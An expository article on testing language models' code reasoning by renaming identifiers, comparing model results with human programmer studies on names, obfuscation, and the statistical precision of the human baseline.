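# Testing whether language models reason about code by changing its names, with human programmers as the baseline

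## Why changing names can test reasoning about code

Identifiers are the names programmers choose for variables (which hold values), functions (reusable pieces of a program), parameters (a function's inputs) and classes (which bundle data with functions). *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson) cites a count in which identifiers make up about a third of the words and symbols in large open-source projects, and about two thirds of the characters. The computer uses identifiers only to tell one thing from another. If a programmer changes `price` to `x` everywhere in a program, it runs exactly as before.

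Researchers use this freedom to run experiments in which they change the names in a program, ask programmers the same question about the old and new versions, and compare the answers. More recently, they have given the same kind of test to language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text and code. With models, the aim is to find out whether a correct answer about a program comes from the program's operations or from the names its author chose.

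### One function under three sets of names

The Python function below takes a list of prices and counts how often a price is higher than the one just before it.

```python
def count_rises(prices):
    if len(prices) == 0:
        return 0
    rises = 0
    previous = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        if price > previous:
            rises = rises + 1
        previous = price
    return rises
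```

The next version has neutral names, placeholders that carry no hint of purpose.

```python
def func1(var1):
    if len(var1) == 0:
        return 0
    var2 = 0
    var3 = var1[0]
    for var4 in var1:
        if var4 > var3:
            var2 = var2 + 1
        var3 = var4
    return var2
```

The last version has misleading names. They are meaningful words, but they suggest that the code finds the highest score in a list, which it does not.

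```python
def find_maximum(scores):
    if len(scores) == 0:
        return 0
    maximum = 0
    candidate = scores[0]
    for score in scores:
        if score > candidate:
            maximum = maximum + 1
        candidate = score
    return maximum
```

Suppose the input is the list `[4, 7, 5, 6, 9, 8]`. The loop reads the six numbers in order, and its steps are the same whatever the variables are called.

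| Number read | `previous`, `var3` or `candidate` | Is the number larger? | `rises`, `var2` or `maximum` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | no | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | no | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | yes | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | yes | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | no | 3 |

Every version returns 3. A reader who believed the name `find_maximum` and skipped the rest would answer 9.

Renaming, in the strict sense, gives an identifier the same new name everywhere it refers to the same thing. Logicians call this alpha-renaming. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a study of source code reconstructed from machine code, contrasts it with scrambling, which replaces each occurrence of a name with a separate random name. Scrambling breaks the links between where a program stores a value and where it uses it. Even one inconsistent replacement in the neutral version above, `return var3` in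 the last line, would make the function return 8. The name `len` stays the same in all three versions because Python defines it, not the function.

Renaming is one kind of semantics-preserving transformation, an edit to a program's text that leaves its behaviour unchanged. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of models that repair faulty programs, uses eight such edits. Three rename local variables, methods or parameters, and another wraps a piece of code in a block that would catch errors. Obfuscation, which deliberately makes code hard to read, often also changes the order in which operations appear in the text. Renaming is useful for testing because it changes only the names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a renaming test called Face/Off, check that each program's parsed structure is otherwise identical before and after. If answers then differ by more than chance, the new names are the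 only possible cause.

Predicting what the function returns for a given list, without running the code, is called output prediction. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) made it a standard test for models, using 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Nguyen, Le and colleagues chose the same task for people in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), reasoning that it has one correct answer and that finding it requires a correct understanding of what the program does. Models have become good at it. GPT-4, the best model Gu and colleagues tested, scored 81% when it wrote out its steps. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses longer programs, mostly from programming contests. Without tools to run code, the strongest model scored 93% on inputs that led to short runs and 77% on inputs that led to longer ones.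 With its reasoning set to the minimum, the same model scored 46% on the short runs.

### Reading down from a guess, reading up from the lines

Theories of how programmers understand code describe two directions of reading. In top-down reading, the programmer guesses what the program is for and looks for lines that confirm the guess. *Software Comprehension* (O'Brien, 2003) reviews the best-known account of this, which Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983. In his account, the first guess is vague and often comes from the program's name alone. The reader then breaks it into more specific guesses until one is concrete enough to check against the code.

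Beacons are the features of code that prompt or confirm such guesses. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives two beacons for a sorting routine: a statement inside a loop that swaps two values, and the procedure name `Sort`. Renaming removes only the beacons that are names, such as `Sort`, so a reader of the neutral version above may still recognise a counter in `var2 = var2 + 1`.

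In bottom-up reading, the programmer takes in statements one at a time, groups a few into a chunk, labels it mentally and then combines chunks. In the neutral function, the lines from `if var4 > var3` to `var3 = var4` become "add one whenever a number is greater than the one before it", and the programmer works out the function's purpose from that. This is slower than top-down reading, and the programmer has to keep more in mind.

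Descriptive names mainly help with the first kind of reading. Someone who sees `count_rises` and `prices` expects a loop, a comparison between neighbours and a counter, finds all three, and finishes in seconds. Misleading names prompt the same process but lead the reader to the wrong conclusion. Someone who sees `find_maximum` also expects a loop and a comparison, and finds both. Only two lines show that the name is wrong: one adds 1 to `maximum` instead of storing the new score, and the other replaces `candidate` on every pass through the loop, whether or not the score was higher.

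O'Brien concludes from the literature that programmers switch between top-down and bottom-up reading as cues turn up. Names can also help a bottom-up reader by recording what the reader has already worked out. If a variable that counts rises is called `var2`, the reader has to remember what it does. The name `rises` would remind them, while `maximum` would remind them of the wrong thing. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect of such a misleading name to the Stroop effect, the interference people feel when they try to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

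There is better evidence that programmers read code in two distinct ways than that names determine which way they use. In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 11 people reading short Java functions. They found lower activation when readers had cues to a function's purpose than when they had to work it out from the individual statements. When the researchers changed only the names, for example turning `arrayAverage` into `ayyaoAwyyaky`, they found no clear effect. One likely reason is that the participants had studied the functions before the scan and could recognise them whatever the names. In a pilot study with the same kind of training, students reported relying on cues to purpose whether or not the names were meaningful.

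### The inference, and what is wrong with it

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for the test in *When Names Disappear*. They argue that code conveys meaning through two channels: its structure, which determines what the program does, and its names, which convey what the programmer intended. Predicting the output for a given input should require only the structure, because the output depends only on the program's behaviour. Renaming leaves that behaviour unchanged, so a model that works out its answer from the behaviour should give the same answer under any set of names. If its answers get worse after renaming, some of its earlier correct answers must have depended on the names.

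Le and colleagues suspect that in such a case the model is using a shortcut, a cue that usually gives the right answer without the reasoning the task is meant to require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that identify cows well on grass but fail when the cow is on a beach, because they had learned to rely on the grass. Testing on ordinary photographs would not reveal this fault, since most of them show cows on grass. Names and behaviour usually match in ordinary code too. Most functions called `find_maximum` return a maximum, so a model that answered from the name would usually be right, and its score would look like skill at following programs. Renaming the function separates the name from the behaviour, just as a photograph of a cow on a beach separates the cow from the grass.

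The comparison is imperfect because programmers choose names to inform whoever reads the code, whereas the grass under a cow is not there to help the viewer. Shen and colleagues therefore aim to measure whether a model gives names too much weight when the names conflict with the code, rather than asking it to ignore names.

A more serious difficulty is that human programmers also do worse when names are bad. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 computer science students, who predicted the output correctly in 40.5% of cases with the original variable names, 38.7% with neutral names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Nobody concludes from such a drop that students cannot reason about code. The everyday explanation is that following a program by hand strains the memory and good names reduce the strain, so people make more slips without them.

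The argument for renaming assumes that a solver working from a program's behaviour gives the same answer under any names. That holds only if the solver makes no errors. Real solvers do make errors, and the names may affect how many. A model's lower score after renaming could therefore mean either that it had been answering from the names, or that it had been tracing the program all along and now loses its place more often.

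Giving people and models the same programs provides a human baseline for judging a model's errors. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) did this in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, using the functions the students had answered. If people who can follow code lose two percentage points when names change, a two-point loss is weak evidence against a model, but a thirty-point loss needs further explanation. Researchers also have to measure how well people do. Gu and colleagues chose functions that they judged a good programmer could solve in about a minute each, but they did not time any programmers. The students in the later experiment, working with pencil and paper on functions of fewer than 15 lines, got most of the answers wrong even before any obfuscation.

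Human performance does not reflect reasoning alone. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people and animals also take shortcuts, and describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. A programmer who answers 9 because the function is called `find_maximum` has taken a shortcut, even if they are able to reason through the code.

### What a tester has to decide

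Each choice in designing a renaming test affects what the result can mean. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) reviewed 95 experiments with human participants, published between 1979 and 2019, and observed that researchers often define comprehension only implicitly, by how they measure it. Their example experiment measured how long professional developers took to find a defect in a snippet whose identifiers were words, abbreviations or single letters. Counting correct predictions of the output would have tested something else. For a test of both models and people, the decisions come in this order.

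1. The baseline. The tester needs a version of each program to count as the original, and has to decide which of its names to keep. The sample functions that Gu and colleagues print are all called `f`, and Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's name with a placeholder even in their unobfuscated version, so neither baseline includes the strongest hint in the running example. Original names can also be poor. Avidan and Feitelson took six methods from widely used Java libraries and found that in three of them the authors' own names helped so little, or misled so much, that removing them made no significant difference. The tester also has to choose the people whose results will serve as the human baseline.

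2. The renamed versions. Neutral names take information away and misleading names add false information, so the two can produce different errors. Le and colleagues, in *When Names Disappear*, used both, along with words from an unrelated field such as medicine and confusable names, which are long runs of similar characters that the eye can hardly tell apart. How many names to change is a separate choice: *HEJ-Robust* changes one per program, while the example above changes all five.

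3. The task. Output prediction has an answer that the code alone determines. An intent task, which asks what the code is for, may not. No amount of reasoning about `func1` will reveal that its numbers are prices, and a summary that leaves prices out is no sign of a failure to follow the code.

4. The scoring. The simplest score is the difference in accuracy between the versions. The flip rate looks at individual items instead: of those answered correctly on the original code, it gives the share answered wrongly after the change. A directional test looks at the wrong answers themselves. On the misleading version of the example, an answer of 9 points to the name, while an answer of 2 looks more like a miscount.

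5. The interpretation. Before seeing any results, the tester should settle what size and kind of change would count against a model, and whether the standard is no change at all or the change that people show. A model whose accuracy falls by as much as the students' did may still have gone wrong for a different reason, and the wrong answers are the first place to look for it.

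## What experiments on programmers found when names were changed

Programmers usually do worse when code loses its descriptive names. The effect ranges from nothing measurable to taking several times as long, and much of this variation comes from what researchers asked people to do. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 papers that compared different ways of writing the same code. They found that 45 scored whether people's answers were correct, 27 timed them and 30 asked for their opinions, including nine that relied on opinions alone. The papers that scored correctness also used different tasks, such as predicting a program's output, answering questions about its behaviour or recalling pieces of its text.

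In the main experiments on names in ordinary code, people had to explain what a function was for, or find or fix a mistake in it. In none of those described below did they have to predict the code's output, which is the usual task for models.

### Full words, abbreviations and single letters

Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, showed programmers twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines. Six were textbook algorithms and six came from production code. Each function had three versions, with names made of full words (`isPrimeNumber`), abbreviations (`isPriNum`) or initials (`pn`). The researchers removed all comments and hid the function's own name. Participants read the code for a minute or two and then described its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers rated the descriptions from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct), with 0 for a missing answer.

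Descriptions scored an average of 3.91 with full words, 3.72 with abbreviations and 3.10 with initials. The drop to initials was statistically significant (larger than chance would usually produce), but the gap between full words and abbreviations was not. For individual functions, the differences were significant in only three of the twelve. People described the sorting algorithm quicksort about equally well whichever type of name was used, probably because they recognised its structure.

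One of the three functions that showed an effect finds prime numbers. With full-word names, participants' descriptions of it received an average rating of 4.98, almost perfect. But the name `isPrimeNumber` contains most of the answer, so a participant who had followed little of the nested loops could still have written that the function finds primes. Ratings like these reflect both a better understanding of the code and information that people read directly from the names.

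The sample was large for this field, but many participants dropped out. Of the 192 people who started, 64 filled in only their personal details, 128 answered at least one question, and 80 of those finished all twelve functions. The researchers saw no sign that dropping out depended on which names appeared in the code people were shown.

In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find mistakes in 15-line functions, a task in which a name is less likely to reveal the answer. One function is meant to join two lists of equal length. It should put each item from the second list at position `index + length`, but the faulty line puts it at `index + 1`, where the next pass through the loop overwrites it. To spot this, a reader has to know both what the function should do and what it does.

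Every developer worked with all three kinds of name, each on a different function, so slow readers affected every condition equally. Developers found 0.78 defects a minute with full words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters, which is the 19% advantage usually quoted from this experiment. The median times were 84 seconds with full words, 99 with abbreviations and 100 with letters. The average gain was about a third as large as the spread of gains between individuals (a standardised effect of 0.32), so many developers probably gained nothing.

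Every function in the experiment began with a comment that described its purpose, and the versions with letters or abbreviations also had a glossary giving the full word for each short name. Developers could look up `f` and learn that it meant `index`, and they spent longer on the comments when the names were short. The 19% therefore reflects the effect of having to look up and remember what names stand for. Losing that information altogether would probably have a larger effect.

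The analysis also left out most participants. Of the 221 people who started, 135 finished, and the researchers removed 63 of those. Some had reported weak C# skills or distractions, and others had needed more than three attempts or more than ten minutes for a defect. These exclusions make the timings cleaner, but they also remove the people who struggled most, some of whom may have struggled because of the names. The result therefore covers only how quickly successful readers work and doesn't estimate how many more errors people make when names are poor.

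*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) adapted the same web-based set-up to compare two kinds of meaningful name. 88 Java developers, half of them aged 23 or younger, looked for defects in 27-line classes that used either short names, mostly single words, or longer compounds. For example, a method called `lowercase` in one version was called `lowercaseFirstLetter` in the other. With the compounds, the developers found defects about 14% (29.5 seconds) faster and scrolled back and forth less.

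This result is more fragile than the one for full words. Each participant searched for only two such defects, one under each kind of name, and the p-value was 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Naming style accounted for about 2% of the variation in times. The researchers again excluded many people. Of the 187 who started, 148 finished and 88 remained after exclusions. Still, neither set of names was meaningless or false, so even replacing an accurate name with a vaguer but still accurate one may slow people down.

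### Why the results for abbreviations disagree

Hofmeister and colleagues found abbreviations no better than letters, but Lawrie and colleagues found them nearly as good as words. In *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*, Scanniello, Risi and colleagues (2017) had 100 participants fix faults in programs with either abbreviated or full-word names. Al Madi and Zang report in *Would a Rose by any Other Name Smell as Sweet?* that neither the time people took nor their success differed significantly, a result that goes further in the same direction as that of Lawrie's group.

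The studies abbreviated names very differently. Lawrie and colleagues used conventional short forms, such as `len` for `length`, and asked an outside programmer to supply one where no convention existed. Hofmeister and colleagues mostly dropped the vowels and kept the first three consonants, which turned `request` into `rqs`. They attribute their disagreement with Lawrie and colleagues to this difference, because `isPriNum` still resembles the words it came from and `rqs` hardly does. An older experiment by Takang, Grubb and Macredie (1996) kept the first two letters of each word, so `CalculateNumericScore` became `CaNuSc`. First-year students rated the program with full names as easier to understand, but, by Lawrie and colleagues' account, only comments improved their scores on an objective test.

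Calling a naming condition "abbreviated" is therefore too imprecise, because it matters whether readers can recover the full word from the abbreviation. Researchers rarely measure this directly.

### Single letters with no measurable cost

In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues asked whether single-letter names do any harm when used selectively. They gave 56 students, most of them undergraduates, a page-long Java function that fills in missing web addresses in a list of forum pages. The function left out page 1, and the students had to fix this bug. One version used full names throughout. Another used single letters for the loop variables and a related local variable, and a third used them for the parameters and the most important list.

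With full variable names, 11 of 17 students succeeded, taking 15.5 minutes on average. With letters for the loop variables, 13 of 18 succeeded, averaging 18.6 minutes. With letters for the important variables (the parameters and the main list), 18 of 21 succeeded, averaging 17.4 minutes. None of the differences was significant. The odds of success were about three times higher with letters for the important variables than with full names, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 15.8. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest harm to a very large benefit from letters. Beniamini and colleagues say that they failed to show a difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

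The researchers also explained what the function did, with examples, before the students saw the code. The students therefore needed the names less than they would have in an experiment where they had to work out the function's purpose themselves.

A second function, written in C, counted the bits set to 1 in a series of bytes. The students had to work out its purpose without help, and only 7 of 26 did so with full names and 8 of 28 with letters. Many did not know the bit operations it used. When a task is so hard that most participants fail whichever names are used, the comparison shows little about the effect of the names.

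When the same students chose between versions of other functions, 71% to 82% picked the one with longer, more descriptive names. Their preferences would have been a poor guide to their measured performance, which is a reason to keep opinion surveys out of a human baseline.

Single letters can also carry meaning. In an online survey by the same group, programmers associated `s` with strings, `t` with time, and `i`, `j` and `k` with loop counters. Replacing `seconds` with `s` may therefore still hint at the original meaning, or suggest a wrong one. The initials used by Lawrie and colleagues have the same weakness. Hofmeister and colleagues avoided most of this problem by assigning letters in alphabetical order.

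### Nine professionals and six library methods

Avidan and Feitelson studied far fewer people but watched them closely. Their nine developers were all men from one division of a technology company, with 3 to 20 years of experience. Over 38 sessions, the developers thought aloud while working out the purpose of Java methods (functions that belong to a class) taken from popular libraries. The researchers hid each method's name and did not let anyone run the code.

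For each method, one group saw the original variable names from the start, while the other began with the variables replaced by letters in alphabetical order. Each developer was in the first group for some methods and in the second for others. When a participant in the second group was satisfied with their answer, or after ten minutes, the researchers restored either the parameter names or the names of the local variables, which exist only inside the method. After another round, they restored the rest.

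| Method and its purpose | Original names from the start | Letters at the start |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse`: reverses part of an array | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny`: finds the earliest position of any of several strings | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween`: collects the text between opening and closing tags | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat`: repeats a string | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
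| `replaceChars`: exchanges characters one by one | 4.5–10 minutes; two of four wrong | 8–12 minutes; all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle`: shortens a string by replacing its middle | one of four wrong; one gave up after 21 minutes | similar times; all correct |

The differences for `reverse`, `indexOfAny` and `substringsBetween` were significant, and for `indexOfAny` even the slowest person with names was faster than the fastest person without them. These gaps are much wider than 19%, but the two groups' times are not quite comparable. For people who began with letters, the time included explaining wrong answers and receiving more names, which made it longer. But most of them had some real names back by the time they answered correctly, so the times understate how long they would have needed with letters alone.

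The original names in `replaceChars` misled people. The method takes a text and two other parameters, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and replaces each character of the text found in `searchChars` with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`. If the text is `hello`, `searchChars` is `el` and `replaceChars` is `ip`, every `e` becomes `i` and every `l` becomes `p`, so the method returns `hippo`. A reader who takes the parameters for a search string and its replacement expects the sequence `el` to become `ip`, which would give `hiplo`.

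Three of the four people who saw the original names first took this second view and said they only needed to confirm it. One corrected himself after studying the code, but the other two kept the wrong answer. Everyone who had started with letters got it right. The shared error is more informative than the error rate because it is the one the names suggest, which is the kind of error a directional test is meant to detect.

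The trouble with `abbreviateMiddle` was vaguer. One variable held a number, although its name was a misspelling of "target string". Participants also asked what the parameter `length` was the length of. The method was hard for reasons unrelated to names too, since people could not see why anyone would want it. The names in `repeat` were merely imprecise, and participants who saw letters instead still had more work to do. All of them looked up the documentation for a library function that the method calls, while nobody with the original names did.

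When asked which names had helped more, participants chose parameters over local variables in 79% of cases. For some methods, the timing of their answers supports this choice. All six people who began `reverse` with letters in place of names, including three who saw the local names first, solved it only after the parameter names appeared. All six had also missed that the range excludes its end position, although the code subtracts 1 there, until they read the name `endIndexExclusive`.

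For `substringsBetween`, the order in which names were restored made no difference. The words "open" and "close" appear in both the parameters `open` and `close` and the local variables `openLen` and `closeLen`, so either set was enough. Avidan and Feitelson suggest that programmers may choose parameter names more carefully because other people rely on them to use the method. They also acknowledge that asking what a method does favours parameters, which describe what goes into it.

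The groups were tiny. Avidan's 2016 thesis behind the study, *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, reports that the comparison for `repeat` had only three people in each group. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the names were useless, particularly since the people with names tended to be faster. The errors in `replaceChars` are more persuasive because a small, separate survey in the thesis found signs of the same errors. Avidan showed developers only the first line of various methods, including the method's name, and asked what each method did. Eight of the nine who answered for `replaceChars` described an ordinary replacement of one string by another.

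In the survey, eight of eleven people correctly described `substringsBetween` from its first line alone, so someone can score well on an intent task without reading the function's body.

### Names that are easy to confuse

Al Madi and Zang tested pairs of names that look alike (`i` and `j`), sound alike (`write` and `right`) or have similar meanings (`count` and `number`). They ran a pilot with 12 computer science students and a main experiment with 31. Each student had up to 15 minutes to fix a mistake in each of three Java programs, and could run the code.

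Al Madi and Zang found that the choice of names had no significant effect on success, time or reported effort. Among the nine more advanced students in the main experiment, those who fixed the program with `i` and `j` took 655 seconds on average, against 439 for those who had `row` and `column`. Beginners were faster with `i` and `j`, averaging 627 seconds against 725. Even a reliable difference would have been hard to interpret because, as Al Madi and Zang point out, `row` and `column` are more informative than `i` and `j` as well as less similar. Pairs like `i` and `j` are also much easier to tell apart than the confusable names that Le and colleagues gave to models.

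Measuring mental effort could in principle reveal a difficulty that people overcome by working harder. The evidence so far is mixed. Brain scans by Siegmund and colleagues showed no clear effect of scrambled names when people had already studied the functions. Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied names and comments that didn't match what the code did. According to Al Madi and Zang, these significantly increased developers' mental workload while they searched for bugs.

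### What the size of the effect depends on

The effect of names depends most clearly on whether the task requires understanding the code. Hofmeister's and Schankin's groups also asked their participants to find syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for. Names made no detectable difference to this task in either experiment. Longer names therefore help when someone has to relate the code to its purpose, and their effect is not simply a matter of being visually easier or harder to read.

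Names also seem to matter more when readers have little other information about the code. The largest differences appeared in Avidan and Feitelson's sessions, where people had no method name, explanatory comments or prior description. The effect was modest when Hofmeister and colleagues supplied a description and a glossary, and undetectable when Beniamini and colleagues explained the function in advance. The studies also differed in their participants, programs and measures, so this pattern is only suggestive. The quicksort results fit it, since a reader who recognises a famous algorithm hardly needs the names.

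Studies disagree on how expertise changes the effect of names. In Lawrie and colleagues' data, initials harmed people more if they felt less comfortable with the programming languages, though years of work or study made no difference to participants' descriptions. Hofmeister and colleagues noticed that naming affected their fastest developers least. Schankin and colleagues, by contrast, found that compound names helped experienced programmers more, cutting the average time from 208 seconds to 160 for people with at least seven years of programming and from 238 to 226 for those with less.

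Schankin and colleagues warn that they did not test whether the two groups differed. A rough calculation from their published averages and test statistics suggests that the experienced group gained about 35 seconds more than the others, with a standard error of about 29 seconds, so the difference could easily be chance. Experience could plausibly increase the benefit of a good name, because experienced readers may have more background knowledge for it to call up, or reduce the benefit, because they are better able to manage without one. Testers should therefore measure the skill of the people in a human baseline and not assume that skill will increase or reduce the effect.

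The kind of identifier probably matters too. Avidan and Feitelson's participants relied more on parameters than on local variables, but Beniamini and colleagues found no significant difference based on which variables they shortened. Neither experiment changed only the function's name, so neither measured the separate effect of a name such as `count_rises`.

Finally, a name helps only if readers take it to mean what the code does, and the programmer who chose it is not always a good judge of that. In Alpern, Lazer and colleagues' *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), programmers replaced meaningless variable names in working code with names of their own. As in an earlier study, two people were unlikely to choose the same name for the same variable. The "original names" in a renaming test are one programmer's choice among many, so some of the measured effect depends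 on how good those names were.

### Null results and the human baseline

A tester who used only the experiments that found an effect would overestimate how much people's performance normally drops when names change. A model with a substantial drop would then look more human than it is. Including null results corrects for this, but some are stronger evidence than others. Hofmeister and colleagues calculated that their syntax-error test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained as little as 4% of the variation, so its null result rules out all but small effects. Beniamini and colleagues' wide interval and Al Madi and Zang's comparisons among nine students rule out very little.

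Most of the positive results are about speed, and the researchers often excluded people who failed. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many more wrong answers a person would give when names are changed, which is the figure needed for comparison with a model's accuracy score.

| Change in names | Effect on people | How secure |
|---|---|---|
| Full words to single letters, when explaining code | Ratings fell from 3.91 to 3.10 out of 5 (Lawrie and colleagues); three of six library methods took minutes longer (Avidan and Feitelson) | Direction well supported; size varies greatly between functions |
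| Full words to single letters, when finding or fixing mistakes | Full words 19% faster (Hofmeister and colleagues); no difference detected when only some names changed (Beniamini and colleagues) | Moderate for speed; little evidence on accuracy |
| Full words to abbreviations | No significant difference (Lawrie and Scanniello groups); full words 19% faster (Hofmeister group) | Mixed; probably depends on whether readers can recover the words |
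| Descriptive compounds to short, mostly single words | Compounds about 14% faster for finding defects (Schankin and colleagues) | Weak; only just significant |
| Shorter or less descriptive names, when finding syntax errors | No difference detected (Hofmeister and Schankin groups) | Fairly secure against all but small effects |
| Unintentionally misleading names, compared with starting from letters | Four of eight attempts failed with the original names on two methods; none failed after starting from letters (Avidan and Feitelson) | Very few people, but the errors on one method matched its names |
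| Names similar in shape, sound or meaning | No significant difference (Al Madi and Zang) | Unresolved; small groups, and some pairs also differed in meaning |

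## How people cope with obfuscated code, and how precise that baseline is

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often people correctly predict a program's output when its names are original, neutral or misleading, which the experiments on ordinary code did not do. They also rearranged the code itself, so their results show how renaming compares with another kind of obfuscation.

### Fifty students, twenty functions, five versions

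The 50 undergraduates had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions each and could not look anything up. The functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, came from HumanEval-X, a collection of short programming problems.

Every function had five versions, so the 600 answers come to about six for each version of each function. No student saw the same function twice. The original version kept the variable names. In the neutral version, for example, a Python variable called `letter` became `var_bc5a`. For the misleading version, the researchers drew each function's new names at random from other people's published code in a single subject area. One function, `fibfib`, became `smoothArea`, and its variable `n` became `_lastNSecs`.

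The other two versions altered the control flow, which is the order in which a program carries out its steps. One kept the variable names and the other also replaced them with neutral ones. In Python the method was control-flow flattening. It cuts a function into blocks, places them side by side inside a single loop, and adds a variable that decides which block runs next. Flattening could turn the earlier `count_rises` function into this:

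```python
def count_rises(prices):
    state = 3
    while True:
        if state == 1:
            if prices[i] > previous:
                rises = rises + 1
            previous = prices[i]
            i = i + 1
            state = 4
        elif state == 2:
            return rises
        elif state == 3:
            if len(prices) == 0:
                return 0
            rises = 0
            previous = prices[0]
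            i = 0
            state = 4
        elif state == 4:
            if i < len(prices):
                state = 1
            else:
                state = 2
```

The program starts in block 3, moves to block 4, alternates between blocks 1 and 4 until no prices are left, and finishes in block 2. For the list `[4, 7, 5, 6, 9, 8]` it still returns 3, after 15 passes through the outer loop. The names are as accurate as before, but the code no longer has the line `for price in prices`, which showed at a glance that the function goes through a list.

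The JavaScript tool instead moved simple operations into separate functions, so a comparison such as `x == y` became a call to a function stored under `VuwWxy['mZikr']`. The reader had to look up that function before they could follow the line.

### Accuracy and time

| Version | All answers correct | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original variable names | 53 of 131 (40.5%) | 29 of 67 (43.3%) | 24 of 64 (37.5%) |
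| Neutral names | 41 of 106 (38.7%) | 10 of 47 (21.3%) | 31 of 59 (52.5%) |
| Misleading names | 46 of 121 (38.0%) | 16 of 61 (26.2%) | 30 of 60 (50.0%) |
| Altered control flow | 42 of 123 (34.1%) | 16 of 62 (25.8%) | 26 of 61 (42.6%) |
| Altered control flow and neutral names | 37 of 119 (31.1%) | 10 of 63 (15.9%) | 27 of 56 (48.2%) |

With both languages combined, renaming lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and altered control flow lowered it by about six. But JavaScript accuracy fell sharply after either kind of renaming, while Python accuracy rose.

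Students spent an average of 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute longer on the other versions. Correct answers tended to be quicker than wrong ones in most versions, but with misleading names, correct answers usually took longer in both languages.

### How much a drop of 2.4 points can tell a tester

The drop from 40.5% to 38.0% comes from 131 answers in one group and 121 in the other, so chance could easily have made it larger or smaller. The standard error measures how large that chance variation typically is. For a proportion *p* based on *n* answers, the square of the standard error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*:

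- original names: 0.405 × 0.595 / 131 = 0.00184
- misleading names: 0.380 × 0.620 / 121 = 0.00195

The sum is 0.00379, and its square root is 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 12 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a gain of about 10 points under misleading names to a loss of about 15. The same calculation for each version gives:

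| Change from the original version | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 1.8 | −10.7 to 14.3 |
| Misleading names | 2.4 | −9.6 to 14.5 |
| Altered control flow | 6.3 | −5.6 to 18.2 |
| Altered control flow and neutral names | 9.4 | −2.5 to 21.2 |

All four intervals include zero. With about 125 answers per version, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true drop is at least about 17 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point drop would require about 6,300 answers per version, roughly fifty times as many as the students gave.

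As a baseline, the pooled result can rule out only large effects. A model's loss of 30 points on these functions would be well outside the range for the students, but any loss from 0 to 12 points would be inside it. A tester who finds that a model loses three points therefore can't conclude that it copes with renaming as people do, because many other results would have matched the human data just as well.

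The calculation also treats the 600 answers as independent, which they were not. Each student gave 12 of them, and students who did well in one language tended to do well in the other (a correlation of 0.44). This doesn't necessarily make the interval too narrow, because students and functions both appeared across several versions, so differences in ability and difficulty partly cancel out. The bigger worry is that renaming may affect some functions much more than others. If so, twenty functions are a small sample, and an interval meant to cover short functions in general should be wider.

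A statistical method called a mixed model can account for such groupings by estimating the differences between participants or programs along with the effect of interest. Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) used one in *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs* to handle repeated answers from 152 Master's students.

### The two languages do not share a baseline

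Misleading names lowered accuracy by 17.1 points for JavaScript (interval 0.8 to 33.3) but raised it by 12.5 points for Python (interval −4.8 to 29.8). These effects differ by about 30 points, and the interval for that difference (6 to 53) excludes zero. The evidence that the effect differed between the two sets of functions is stronger than the evidence for any overall effect of misleading names.

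The pooled drop of 2.4 points averages two opposite results, so it describes neither well. It could also mislead someone who tests a model only on JavaScript functions, because a 30-point loss is far outside the pooled human interval but within the one for JavaScript.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names invited wrong assumptions, and that students traced the code more carefully without them. For one function, students who saw the original names got the contents of the output right but did not write it as a list. More students answered correctly when `letter` became `var_bc5a`. This is weak support, because it is one example with about six answers per version.

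The programming language may not be the cause either. The researchers drew the Python and JavaScript functions separately and obfuscated them with different tools. The number of answers also varied, from 47 for JavaScript with neutral names to 67 for JavaScript with the original names. If harder functions happened to appear more often in one version, they would account for part of the difference between versions. Nguyen and colleagues say more testing is needed to show which gaps are reliable.

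### What the five versions leave out

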